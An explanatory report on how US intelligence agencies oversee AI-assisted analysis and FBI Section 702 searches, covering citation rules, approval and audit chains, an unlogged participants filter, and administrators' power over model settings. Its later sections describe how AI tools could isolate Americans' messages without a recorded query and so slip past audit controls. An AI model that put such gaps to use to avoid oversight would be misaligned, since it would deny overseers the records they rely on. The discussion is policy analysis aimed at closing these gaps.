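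When an AI tool's output isn't based on an existing report, the tool itself becomes a source. For example, an image-recognition model might count trucks in 10,000 commercial satellite pictures and find that traffic at a depot has doubled. ODNI added rules for such cases in December 2024 in a supplementary standard, ICS 206-01, which also covers generative AI, according to Federal News Network. According to Pangea Research's *Sourcing for OSINT*, a guide for practitioners, analysts must cite an AI tool in enough detail for a reader to judge what it contributed, because a different model version, prompt or setting can change the result. In the truck example, the reader would also want the model's error rate and the threshold at which it counted a shape as a truck.

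ICS 206-01 applies to public and commercially available information. When a model summarises secret reports, Hall has to follow the general rules of ICD 206 and any her agency has added. Under ICD 206, if an analyst cites material that the agency doesn't store systematically, such as the transcript of a chatbot session, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. But if an AI answer shaped the whole draft and Hall cites only the underlying reports, ICD 206 doesn't require anyone to keep the answer.

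### Likelihood and confidence

Analysts who express a probability in words must use one of two sets of terms from ICD 203:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
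| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence is how strong the analyst's basis is for that judgment. Anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. An analyst might also give a candidate in an obscure foreign election a 50% chance, but with low confidence, because she has seen only one poll and doesn't trust it. To prevent confusion, ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

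When a language model's output includes the word "likely", the word may not correspond to a probability of 55–80%, and the model may have copied it from a report whose author meant something else. Hall has to choose the term herself, based on the evidence.

### A meeting that may not have happened

Suppose Hall is investigating a chip dealer and asks the tool for his recent contacts. The AI summary cites two reports as confirming that he met a shipping broker in Rotterdam on 12 May, and Hall opens both.

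The first report, dated 10 May, comes from an informant who had heard from a port employee that the dealer and the broker were planning to meet in Rotterdam two days later. The model presented this plan as a meeting that had taken place. The second report, from a partner country's intelligence service, describes the same plan, but its source note leads back to the same informant, so it does not independently confirm the first.

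Hall looks for other evidence and finds a hotel record that places the broker in Rotterdam on the night of 12 May, but he works in the city about three days in five. She finds nothing on the dealer's whereabouts.

A rough calculation, which ODNI doesn't require, shows how much the double counting matters. Say the informant's report alone gives Hall a 40% probability that the meeting took place. If it did, the broker was certainly in the city. If it didn't, there was still a 60% chance that he was there. The hotel record therefore changes the odds to

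(0.4 / 0.6) × (1 / 0.6) ≈ 1.11,

which is a probability of about 53%, a "roughly even chance". Now suppose Hall had mistaken the second report for independent evidence, four times as probable if the men met as if they didn't. The odds would have risen to 4.44 and the probability to about 82%, or "very likely". She rewrites the claim:

> There is a roughly even chance that the dealer and the broker met in Rotterdam on 12 May. A port employee told an informant on 10 May that they planned to meet, and a hotel record places the broker in the city on the night of 12 May. We have low confidence in this judgment because the account of the plan is second-hand and we do not know where the dealer was. The broker often works in Rotterdam and may have been there on other business. Evidence that the dealer was elsewhere would rule out a meeting.

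Hall cites the informant's report in one endnote and the hotel record in another. She doesn't cite the partner service's report as corroboration, and she leaves out the port employee's name because the reader doesn't need it. She also reports the model's error. ICD 505 requires agencies to tell users how to give feedback on a tool's performance and to have a process for handling inaccurate output.

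### The supervisor's review

ICD 203 makes the head of each agency responsible for ensuring that its assessments meet the standards. In ICD 206, ODNI defines a disseminated product as one that the agency has "reviewed or validated". Neither directive specifies who reviews the product, which sources the reviewer must open or how long the review should take. Pruitt could therefore satisfy a lax agency by checking only that the endnotes exist.

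A useful review of the Rotterdam claim would start with the informant's report. If Pruitt reads the AI summary first, she may see a meeting in the report because she expects one. Asking the same model to check the draft is little better, since it may misread the plan again. The CIA may soon face this problem, because Deputy Director Michael Ellis foresees AI assistants both drafting assessments and verifying findings, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*.

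Pruitt may also introduce an error. If she insists on "very likely" and Hall disagrees, Hall can complain through her agency's own procedures. If those fail, or if she thinks they won't keep her complaint confidential, she can go to ODNI's analytic ombuds, an official who handles complaints about bias, politicisation and poor tradecraft. The ombuds can arbitrate, make recommendations and start an inquiry, but ICD 203 doesn't give the ombuds the power to block the assessment.

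In an emergency, an agency may release an assessment before the sourcing is complete, but it must reissue the assessment with full sourcing as soon as feasible and within 30 days. AI makes this exception more tempting because a model can draft an assessment in a minute, while checking it takes an afternoon. The reader may act on the assessment before the endnotes are ready.

Agencies also evaluate a selection of assessments against the standards after release. ODNI has a rating scale for this, but *The ODNI Rating Scale* (van Gelder, 2019) questions whether it is reliable (raters would agree on a score) and valid (the score measures good analysis). People outside government can't easily check assessments themselves, because ICD 206 requires agencies to remove the sourcing information before publishing them.

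### Accountability and the notice about AI

Under ICD 505, the ODNI directive on AI that also contains the classification rules, staff remain responsible and accountable for the analysis, decisions and outcomes that follow from using AI. If Hall had copied the false meeting into her assessment, the error would have been hers. Staff must also understand the appropriate use of each tool they use, and be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" its findings when appropriate. They need the means to do this as well as permission. Hall could challenge the Rotterdam claim because the tool linked to its sources and she had time to read them.

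Agencies must also inform recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive. They may omit the notice if operational needs, the protection of sources and methods, or security prevent it. ICD 505 sets no threshold for "substantially". Hall rewrote every word about Rotterdam, but the tool chose which reports she saw first, so it is unclear whether a notice is necessary. The exceptions are also broad, and ODNI doesn't tell staff to record which one they relied on, so an auditor may be unable to tell a justified omission from a forgotten notice.

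Most of the directive, including the notice rule, doesn't apply to AI that is free to the public, as long as the agency uses it lawfully, without modification and on the same terms as the public. A reader might therefore get a notice about a paragraph written by the agency's own model but not about a similar one written by a free chatbot.

Avril Haines signed ICD 505 in January 2025, three days before she left office as Director of National Intelligence. A later technical amendment reflects President Trump's repeal of an order on diversity in the federal workforce. The directive relies on NSM-25, a national security memorandum of October 2024 that a presidential memorandum rescinded in June 2026. An archived copy of the directive stored on 30 July 2026 still cites NSM-25, which suggests that ODNI had not replaced the text by then, though it may have done so since. The rescission matters most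 for the directive's risk-management rules and impact assessments, which refer to NSM-25 for their content. The duties to remain accountable, challenge output and notify recipients don't refer to it.

### How much to delegate

In *AI and Expertise*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, a counterintelligence analyst with the pen name William Martin starts from the idea that intelligence is itself a form of delegation. Policymakers can't sit in on a foreign government's deliberations or inspect an enemy's missiles, so they rely on an intelligence service to observe and interpret for them. On this view, an analyst who hands work to a model adds another link to an existing chain of delegation. But a policymaker can question an analyst about her reasons, and her agency can discipline her for carelessness. Neither remedy works on a model, which is a good reason for ODNI to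 keep accountability with staff.

Other writers in the journal want faster change. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns that the agencies could become obsolete unless they rethink how they produce intelligence. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025) proposes that collection, analysis and dissemination happen at the same time instead of in the traditional sequence. That would leave no obvious place for Pruitt's review, since the reader could already have the analysis while she was checking it. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has also called for speed: "We have to move fast. We have to be aggressive" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*).

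McMahon is more cautious and wants ODNI to amend ICD 203 to put beyond doubt that the analyst owns the analysis. ODNI wrote that principle into ICD 505 seven months after his paper appeared. Pfaff (2026), a researcher at the National Intelligence University, calls generative AI the first "cognitive technology" in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, because it can form hypotheses and summarise as well as store and sort. Pfaff considers it well suited to some tasks, such as filtering large data sets for relevant information.

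Filtering may be riskier to delegate than it looks, because a reviewer can check an invented fact in a draft but can't tell from the text that the filter dropped a report. Hall needed only a few minutes to trace the supposed meeting to its reports. If the tool had found no mention of a meeting, she would have had to search the whole collection again to be sure. An agency that delegates filtering should therefore test it regularly on collections where staff already know which reports are relevant.

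Better records would make more delegation defensible. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that the finished document usually omits the alternatives an analyst considered and the biases she weighed. It proposes that AI tools record each step, and that this searchable log replace the document as the main product. Pruitt could then see that Hall had rejected the second report, and why. But she would have far more to read, and a log of what the model did wouldn't necessarily show what Hall was thinking.

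The AI-generated report that Ellis announced in April 2026 is at the far end of the scale. According to The Decoder, he expects humans to keep making the important decisions. Under ICD 505, someone at the CIA is still accountable for the report, but neither The Decoder nor Semafor names that person or says whether anyone outside the agency received the report.

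## Approval before and audit after: FBI searches of intercepted messages

Hall's agency is invented, but the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) has rules much like hers. When FBI staff want to search for an American in messages that the US government intercepted from foreigners, one person asks, another approves, and two teams of auditors check the record afterwards. The software is a search system for stored messages, not an AI model. The example is useful because the government has counted the searches and errors for years, and comparable figures for AI tools in intelligence work are hard to find.

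Most of the numbers come from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (April 2026). The board is a federal body that reviews how counterterrorism programmes affect privacy. Its staff wrote the report, and the board, which listed only one member, did not vote on it.

### The database and who may search it

Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 2008. It allows the government to intercept the messages of foreigners outside the United States, and to compel phone and internet companies to help, without a separate court order for each target. Once a year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence certify the purposes and procedures, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether to approve them. The section lapsed on 12 June 2026, but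 the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders stay valid until they expire. The latest approval runs until March 2027, so the rules described here still apply until then.

The government may not target Americans under Section 702, but when a foreign target corresponds with an engineer in Ohio, the engineer's messages go into the database too. The government targets nearly 350,000 foreigners a year, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). The FBI ordinarily receives raw messages only from targets relevant to its own full national security investigations, about 3% of the total in 2025. It can therefore search the messages of roughly 10,000 foreigners and the people who wrote to them.

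A U.S. person query is a search with a term, such as an e-mail address, that is reasonably likely to identify a specific U.S. person. It needs no warrant and collects no new data. The term may belong to a company or a piece of American infrastructure, so the number of queries doesn't equal the number of people searched for.

Every query must meet a three-part standard. The analyst must be looking for foreign intelligence, must have specific facts that make the search reasonably likely to find some, and must design the search so that it returns little else. A search for only a common surname could fail the third part, however good the reason for it.

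### One search, step by step

Suppose an FBI analyst is investigating a foreign company that buys missile parts and learns that the company has been writing to the engineer in Ohio. She wants to search the intercepted messages for his e-mail address.

1. **Opt-in.** She selects the Section 702 data as one of the collections to search. Until the summer of 2021, the system included it unless the user opted out, and many staff searched it by accident.
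2. **Written reason.** She states the facts that make the search likely to find foreign intelligence. From 2021, staff had to do this after the search but before opening any messages. Since September 2023, they have had to do it before searching.
3. **Approval.** A supervisor or an FBI attorney with access to the data approves the search. She may go ahead without approval if she reasonably believes that the search could help avert a threat to life or serious bodily harm.
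4. **Search.** The system runs the search and records the term, the date, her identity and her reason.
5. **FBI audit.** A team of seven auditors in the FBI's Inspection Division reviews every U.S. person query, week by week. They check the approval as well as the reason.
6. **Justice Department audit.** An attorney from the department, which oversees the FBI, reviews the same search independently. The law allows 180 days for this, but the department also works through the records weekly.

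The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which Congress passed in April 2024, introduced the approval requirement and the complete Justice Department audit. It also wrote several existing FBI policies into law, including the opt-in and the requirement to give a reason before searching. The National Security Agency (NSA) already required approval for its own U.S. person queries.

An analyst who must give her reason before a search can't base it on the results. If she finds an incriminating e-mail first and justifies the search afterwards, almost any search looks reasonable. Prior approval can stop a bad search, whereas an audit can only find it later and discourage others. But auditors see searches from the whole organisation, and may notice that one office keeps giving the same weak reason.

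All three reviewers start from the analyst's own account, which is a weakness. According to the oversight board's staff, the Justice Department examines the written reason, the search term, the date and the analyst's identity. If she falsely wrote that the engineer had offered guidance parts to the company, an auditor couldn't tell from those four items and would have to open the case file. The approver may know the case better, but if he is her supervisor, he probably also wants her to solve it.

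### Batches and sensitive names

An analyst can run many searches as a batch, with one written reason for all of them. Typically, she wants to compare the numbers in a terrorist's captured phone with the intercepted messages. Each number must meet the standard on its own. If two of 50 fail, the auditors count all 50 searches as violations.

Between 2019 and 2021, the Justice Department found tens of thousands of improper searches that had been run in batches. In June 2021 the FBI started requiring an attorney's approval for batches of 100 terms or more, and in September 2023 it extended the rule to every batch. A supervisor's approval isn't enough. Since then, auditors have found only a few improper batch searches, generally because the attorney and the analyst had misunderstood each other about how the search was designed. This improvement came even as the number of batch searches rose from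 673 in 2024 to 3,486 in 2025.

Some search terms need more senior approval. An FBI attorney must approve searches for religious organisations or prominent people in them, and the Deputy Director must approve searches for political or media organisations or prominent people in them. If the term identifies a member of Congress, the FBI must also notify congressional leaders, unless its Director waives the notice. The FBI once also required approval for terms with an academic connection, but dropped that category because Congress hadn't included it in the 2024 act.

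Sensitive searches rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI told the board's staff that the increase probably reflected operational need and staff who had become more familiar with the rules, but it hadn't formally studied the question. Few violations were reported, which is reassuring about procedure, but without the breakdown by category, outsiders can't tell whether the extra 612 searches concerned foreign spies' contacts in churches, or reporters, or politicians.

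### What the search counts include

| Year | FBI | NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | 4,684 |
| 2023 | 57,094 | about 3,800 |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 7,845 |
| 2025 | 7,413 | 7,724 |

The FBI column counts each search term only once, even if an analyst searched for it five times. The other column includes some terms that agencies approved but never used, and leaves out NSA searches of data about messages, such as who contacted whom. The columns are therefore only roughly comparable, but the FBI evidently no longer accounts for most of the total.

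FBI searches fell by about 87% between 2023 and 2025. The entire drop came by the end of 2024, the year general pre-approval became law, and the number rose somewhat in 2025. But the FBI had started requiring advance reasons and attorney approval for all batches in September 2023, so we can't tell from the figures how much any one rule contributed. One of several possible explanations for the 2025 rise is searches for material that prosecutors must preserve or hand over in court cases. The FBI may search solely for evidence of a crime only to meet those obligations or to avert a threat to life. It ran 114 of these evidence-only searches with U.S. person terms in 2024 and 1,081 in 2025, though the 2025 count includes repeats.

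The FBI ran 3,171,012 U.S. person queries in the first half of 2021 and 223,041 in the second half, a drop of 93%. The opt-in very likely prevented accidental searches, but the drop doesn't show how many. The board's staff attribute the first figure "almost entirely" to several large batches by one user, who was looking for possible American victims of a Russian cyber operation against critical infrastructure. If those batches made up more than 93% of the first-half total, searches by everybody else rose. The approval rule for large batches also began in June 2021 and may have contributed to the drop.

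### How to read 98.66% compliance

In the year to April 2025, 98.66% of the FBI's U.S. person queries followed all the rules, and 99.3% met the three-part standard. So about half of the violations were queries that met the standard but broke some other rule. At the FBI's recent volumes, an error rate of 1.34% comes to between 74 and 99 improper queries a year.

Earlier rates came from samples. Justice Department reviewers usually visited 20 to 30 field offices a year and looked at about 90 days of searches in each, and some small offices went four years without a visit. One person's errors could distort the result. For December 2023 to May 2024, the reviewers reported an error rate of 5.29% for all FBI queries, including searches for foreigners, which they attributed largely to one analyst's misunderstanding of the rules. Without that analyst's errors the rate would have been 1.61%, so the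 analyst accounted for roughly 70% of the violations. The later 98.66% figure covers different searches and comes from a different method, so it does not prove that the error rate fell by three-quarters.

Complete auditing solves the sampling problem only for searches the FBI has identified as U.S. person queries. If an analyst wrongly labels the Ohio engineer as a foreigner, the search for her needs no pre-approval and isn't covered by the complete audit. The Justice Department may still catch the mistake when it checks labels in its sample reviews, but the 98.66% figure wouldn't include it.

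The audits are manageable mainly because the FBI runs so few searches. In 2025, the seven FBI auditors had about 143 U.S. person queries to review each week, or about 20 each, on top of their other work. At the 2022 volume, each would have had about 330 a week.

### Searches that staff may be avoiding

A low number of searches is good for privacy if the searches the FBI didn't run were unnecessary, but it could be dangerous if some of them would have connected a foreign attacker with a helper in the United States. Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has systematically studied whether those searches were needed.

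The Justice Department suggested that staff might avoid lawful searches because they have to fill in a long form and wait for approval, get tired of answering auditors' questions, and fear discipline over an honest mistake. Repeated negligence brings escalating penalties, and an office's record affects its leaders' bonuses and promotions. The department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, heard the same worry from witnesses, but the witnesses relied mostly on conversations and impressions.

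The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board also reports anecdotal evidence that some FBI staff read through the intercepted messages by hand instead of searching them. The board's staff call this inefficient, and it may also be worse for privacy. A search for the engineer's address brings up his messages. An analyst who reads everything the foreign company sent and received also sees the messages of every other American it wrote to, and none of this reading is counted as a U.S. person query. If the practice is common, part of the fall in searches comes from staff reading by hand instead.

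The size of the problem is unknown, but measuring it wouldn't be difficult. Auditors could take a sample of closed investigations, ask independent analysts which searches the facts would have justified, and compare their answers with the searches that staff ran.

### The participants filter

In August 2024, Justice Department reviewers visiting an FBI field office noticed a function called the participants filter, which none of the checks covered. One of the FBI's main systems for FISA data had included it since 2014.

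Suppose the analyst searches for the foreign company's own address. This isn't a U.S. person query, so she needs no pre-approval. The search returns 4,000 messages. The filter then lists everyone who corresponded with the company, with the number of messages for each. She selects the engineer and sees only his 63 messages. Searching those results for his address would have given her the same messages, but she hasn't had to give a reason or get approval, and the system hasn't recorded her selection.

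In February 2025 the Justice Department decided that each use of the filter was a new query, because of how the system worked internally, and had the FBI turn the filter off. The FBI rebuilt it to record each use and show the usual prompts. The department accepted the new version later that year, and the FBI turned the filter back on.

The oversight board's staff consider the past risk to privacy minimal, because the filter nearly always showed a subset of the messages the analyst had already retrieved. The Justice Department argued that if the first search was proper, most of the narrower ones probably met the standard too. This argument has some merit, because an analyst with a good reason to read the company's mail will often have a good reason to read the engineer's part of it.

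But the argument would apply to every U.S. person query, since each one shows a subset of messages that the government already holds. Congress regulated those queries anyway because it wanted to control when officials single out an American. An analyst might have a good reason to search for the company but no good reason to single out a journalist who once asked it for a comment.

The department found no information affirmatively showing that staff had used the filter for improper searches of Americans. This is weak evidence that no such searches occurred, because the system kept no record of the filter's use. The board's staff acknowledge that nobody can now count how many times it was used.

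The published compliance rate is *C*/*N*, where *N* is the number of recorded U.S. person queries and *C* is the number of those that followed every rule. This rate leaves out the *F* times staff used the filter to pick out an American. None of those searches had an approval or a written reason, so unless an emergency exception applied, including them would make the rate *C*/(*N* + *F*).

Suppose there were 6,000 recorded searches in the audited year, and that 95% of the unrecorded ones would have met the three-part standard if anybody had asked. Both numbers are invented, as are the values of *F*:

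| Unrecorded filter searches for Americans | Followed every rule | Met the three-part standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| 60 | 97.7% | 99.3% |
| 600 | 89.7% | 98.9% |
| 6,000 | 49.3% | 97.2% |

On these assumptions, the filter makes little difference if you mainly care whether staff had good reasons, but it could make an enormous difference if you care whether a second person approved each search. The size of that difference can't be estimated from the published 98.66%. The filter was available for about ten of the twelve months that the figure covers.

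The 2024 count of 5,518 searches has the same gap because it excludes every use of the old filter, while the 2025 count should include uses of the rebuilt one. Some of the apparent rise in 2025 could therefore come from more complete counting.

### Tools that search on the user's behalf

The filter failed because its designers had thought of it as a way to view results, and the rules applied to searches. AI tools make the distinction between viewing and searching much less clear still. An analyst can ask a language model to sort messages, group them by sender, summarise each group and point out anything unusual. Any of these steps may single out an American without anyone typing that person's name.

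The agencies define a query as the use of one or more terms, generally keywords or identifiers, to retrieve raw Section 702 information. It's unclear how this definition applies to a request such as "what did the people in Ohio want from the company?" The request names nobody, but the answer may consist entirely of the engineer's messages. An agency that uses a tool that accepts such requests on intercepted data would do better to define a query by its effect, so that any step that isolates a particular American's messages needs a reason and an approval.

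The database can enforce part of this. If the tool has to make a second request to get the engineer's messages, the database can hold that request for approval and record it, regardless of which program sent it. This would have caught the participants filter, but not a model that has already received all 4,000 messages and sorts them by person in its working memory, because that model makes no second request. For that case, the agency could replace Americans' names and addresses with labels such as "U.S. person 3" before the model reads anything, and reveal one only after approval. That takes work, and software will sometimes mistake an American for a foreigner.

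Volume is the other difficulty. An agent that pursues leads for an afternoon might propose 1,000 searches for Americans, seven times what the FBI's auditors now review in a week. The FBI's handling of batch searches offers a workable precedent. One attorney sees the whole list in advance, every term has to meet the standard, and a single term that fails disqualifies the whole batch. The last rule gives the analyst a reason to cut the agent's list before she submits it. The attorney would need to see the actual terms, because approving "follow-up searches as needed" would let the model choose them.

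Weekly audits may also be too slow for such a tool. Congress asked ODNI to study whether the FBI could monitor compliance in nearly real time. In May 2025 ODNI concluded that the FBI lacked the resources to introduce the technology within a year.

### Three favourable reviews and an unpublished ruling

Three outside reviews have been broadly favourable to the reforms. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the FBI's current procedures on 18 March 2025, in an opinion that ODNI released that September. According to the board's staff, the court found that the FBI "seems to be improving" in how it applies the standard. The court had figures from 17 field divisions, where 99.1% of the queries that the Justice Department reviewed, including searches for foreigners, met the standard. In the same opinion, the court treated using the participants filter as querying, not as sorting earlier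 results.

The Inspector General concluded in an October 2025 review that the FBI appeared to have ended the widespread improper searches of a few years earlier. The board's staff reached much the same view in April 2026.

The three institutions' measurements were not independent of one another. The Inspector General relied on audit reports by the FBI and the Justice Department, the court relied on the department's sample, and the board's staff relied largely on the same material. An error in the logs would therefore affect all three measurements. The filter was one such error, and reviewers found it by visiting an office rather than by rereading the logs.

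The court's next ruling is still secret, so everything publicly known about it comes from officials and the press. The court renewed its approval in March 2026, according to lawmakers and congressional aides cited by the Congressional Research Service. Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, who lead the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the administration asking it to publish the ruling within 15 days. Senator Ron Wyden read their letter into the Congressional Record on 30 April. The ruling had not been published by 22 June.

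Macon (2026), in *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA*, dates the ruling to 17 March and reports that it was still secret in mid-November, two months after a legal deadline of 13 September. Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff have said the ruling covers how analysts can read Americans' messages without a warrant. That description would fit a tool like the participants filter, but also many other practices. Macon, who writes for a campaigning website, also links the ruling to 278,000 FBI searches in a single year and to a finding that the FBI violated the Constitution. The number matches none of the annual counts since 2022 and appears to come from an older ruling, so the constitutional finding may be old as well.

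### Is a colleague's approval enough?

Supporters of Section 702 argue that the program is valuable and the present checks work. NSA reporting from Section 702 contributed to 63% of the articles in the President's Daily Brief in 2025, up from 59% in 2024. The board's staff also learned that searches for U.S. persons had helped stop threats to life and infrastructure, although the public version of their report can't describe all of them. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, has called Section 702 the country's "most rigorously overseen" surveillance program and says he has seen no evidence of abuse, according to Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026).

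The government objects above all to a warrant requirement. KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026) reports that Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, told Congress in January that requiring a separate warrant for information the agencies had already collected lawfully would be a mistake. The 2021 search for victims of Russian hacking shows one practical difficulty. A power company under attack is not a suspect, so the FBI might have had no probable cause to show a judge, even though the company would presumably have welcomed the search.

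In November 2026, more than two dozen groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote to congressional leaders that agencies had used Section 702 under the earlier rules to spy on protesters, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The groups also argue that AI makes reform more urgent because it lets the government analyse Americans' data more cheaply and at greater scale (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*). They want officials to get a judge's approval before reading an American's messages.

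They have a point about independence. An FBI supervisor, an FBI attorney and a Justice Department auditor all work for the same branch of government, and a president who wanted to misuse the database would appoint the people at the top of each chain. The 98.66% compliance rate measures whether staff followed the rules, not whether the rules protect people well enough. Supporters can answer that the surveillance court doesn't automatically approve what it receives. In February 2025 it rejected the NSA's and CIA's proposed rules for handling data on drug trafficking because they didn't protect information about Americans well enough, and it approved them only after changes. But the court reviews procedures and reports of violations rather than approving each search.

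Appeals courts haven't resolved the dispute either. All three that have considered the matter held that the government needs no warrant to collect Americans' messages incidentally while lawfully targeting foreigners. A later search for one of those Americans is a separate act, and Congress has to decide who should approve it. A warrant rule is more practical now that the FBI runs fewer searches. If every search had needed a warrant, a court would have faced over 100,000 applications in 2022 and about 7,400 in 2025. The 2025 figure is still about 140 a week, and many could be urgent.

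According to the board's staff, the FBI moved its audit office into the Inspection Division in 2025 and kept the same function and number of auditors. The office lost its separate standing and now answers to the head of that division. Mother Jones reports that the FBI closed an office that monitored for Section 702 abuses, a common criticism that is partly wrong.

### Where the law stands

The 2024 act renewed Section 702 for only two years. In April 2026 Congress passed two short extensions because the House couldn't agree on a longer one. Republican opponents had defeated both a five-year deal with some changes and an 18-month renewal without any (Kim, 2026, *House approves short-term extension of key surveillance law*).

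On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal. The bill would have let only FBI attorneys, and no longer supervisors, approve searches. It would also have required a written justification to ODNI for every search and set a penalty of up to five years in prison for deliberate misuse. For role separation, the change of approver is probably the most important, because an attorney has less stake in the case than the analyst's own boss. But House leaders had attached an unrelated ban on a digital dollar, which the Senate's Republican leader rejected. On 5 June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reports that seven Republicans joined the Democrats. Section 702 lapsed a week later.

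Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified in November that the number of intercepted communications had not fallen substantially since the lapse. He still wants a prompt renewal because he fears internet companies may refuse to cooperate. The Congressional Research Service notes that the government can still ask the court to compel them, and that they remain protected from lawsuits while the existing directives are in effect.

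The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) reports that Clayton, Attorney General Todd Blanche and CIA Director John Ratcliffe then asked Congress to renew the section before the handover, because the next Congress would probably impose a stricter warrant rule. Himes and Warner, both Democrats, also want a quick renewal, but Warner thinks it can pass this year only as part of a larger bill. Reform groups oppose that because lawmakers would get no separate vote on a warrant. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill* (Guariglia, 2026) makes the same objection.

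No vote on a renewal appears to have taken place by 4 December. On 3 December, Senate Majority Leader John Thune began the procedure for a package to keep the government funded after 11 December. He told reporters that the package might include the annual defence bill and a farm bill (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*), but the text was still under negotiation.

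If Congress does nothing, the court's approval expires at midnight on 16 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need an individual order from the surveillance court to intercept a foreigner's messages inside the United States. The order would require probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

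## Who controls the system itself: administrators, AI officers and vendors

The FBI's checks missed the participants filter for a decade because they covered only what analysts did with the software, and the filter was part of the software itself. Anyone who can change a tool can change what all its users see. In US intelligence agencies, administrators, chief AI officers and the companies that supply the models all have some of that power.

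### What an administrator can change

Webb, the administrator at the invented agency, can't open a case file, but he can affect every case by changing a setting. The table lists six settings and, for each, a suggested second person to approve changes.

| Setting | How a change can alter decisions | Who should approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and roles | A second account lets somebody approve his own searches | The personnel office, which knows who holds which post |
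| Data connections | A new database brings in people the agency had no reason to examine, and a lost connection hides evidence | The lawyer or privacy officer responsible for the data |
| Score threshold | A lower threshold flags more people, a higher one fewer | The head of the team that checks the leads |
| Standing instructions to the model | Text that the model receives before every question can make it omit or stress certain facts | A senior analyst responsible for tradecraft |
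| Model version | The same question may get a different answer, and earlier test results may no longer hold | A tester who doesn't work for the administrator |
| Log retention | Early deletion destroys the records an auditor needs | The auditor |

ICD 505, the directive on AI, requires agencies to have a process for approving a tool for a particular use. ODNI lets agencies decide who approves later changes to the tool's settings.

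Standing instructions are probably the easiest to get wrong with good intentions. Analysts complain that the summaries are too long, so Webb adds the sentence "Leave out uncorroborated reports." The summaries get shorter, but if the only informant who contradicts the main account of a case is uncorroborated, he no longer appears in any of them, and Hall can't tell from reading one that anything is missing. A senior analyst would probably have spotted the problem in the wording, but she would spot it more reliably if Webb had to run the same 200 test questions with the old and new instructions and show her the answers that changed.

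Shorter log retention can leave auditors without the records they need, though it can look equally harmless. If Webb cuts retention from two years to 90 days to save storage, an auditor who has 180 days to review a search may find that its record has already been deleted.

An administrator may also have an AI tool write the change. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes rules that took effect on 8 September 2026. Pentagon software teams must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a human must review and approve AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. These rules cover software development, and a sentence added to a model's standing instructions might not count as code, even though it can change the results as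 much as code can.

### A lower threshold and six times the leads

A face-matching tool gives each pair of pictures a similarity score and reports a lead when the score reaches a threshold *t*. Suppose the agency's port cameras photograph 100,000 people a week and the tool compares each of them with a watchlist of 200. That makes 20 million comparisons. The expected number of leads is

*L*(*t*) = *k* × *h*(*t*) + 20,000,000 × *f*(*t*),

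where *k* is the number of listed people who pass the cameras, *h*(*t*) the share of them the tool recognises, and *f*(*t*) the share of comparisons between different people that wrongly reach the threshold. With *k* = 20 and invented error rates, the results are:

| | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed people recognised | 80% | 90% |
| False-match rate | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
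| Correct leads per week | 16 | 18 |
| False leads per week | 20 | 200 |
| All leads per week | 36 | 218 |
| Share of leads that are correct | 44% | 8% |

After the tool misses a smuggler, Webb lowers the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70. The analysts get six times as many leads, but only two of the extra 182 are correct. At half an hour per lead, their work rises from 18 hours a week to 109. If nobody gives them more time, they can spend about five minutes on each lead. If they confirmed all 16 correct leads before the change and now dismiss more than two of the 18 because they are rushed, the agency will identify fewer listed people than before.

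The lower threshold could still be the right choice. If the agency is looking for a man who is about to plant a bomb, a better chance of finding him may be worth 200 false leads. But that depends on the stakes and on how many analysts are free, which the head of the team knows and Webb doesn't. An emergency approval should also have an end date, because otherwise the emergency setting tends to become the normal one.

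An audit of individual analysts wouldn't reveal the change to the threshold, since each of them handled the leads properly, so the log has to record the threshold that produced each lead. A threshold that is too high is even harder to notice, because it removes leads before anyone sees them and so nobody complains.

### The NSA's two-person rule after Snowden

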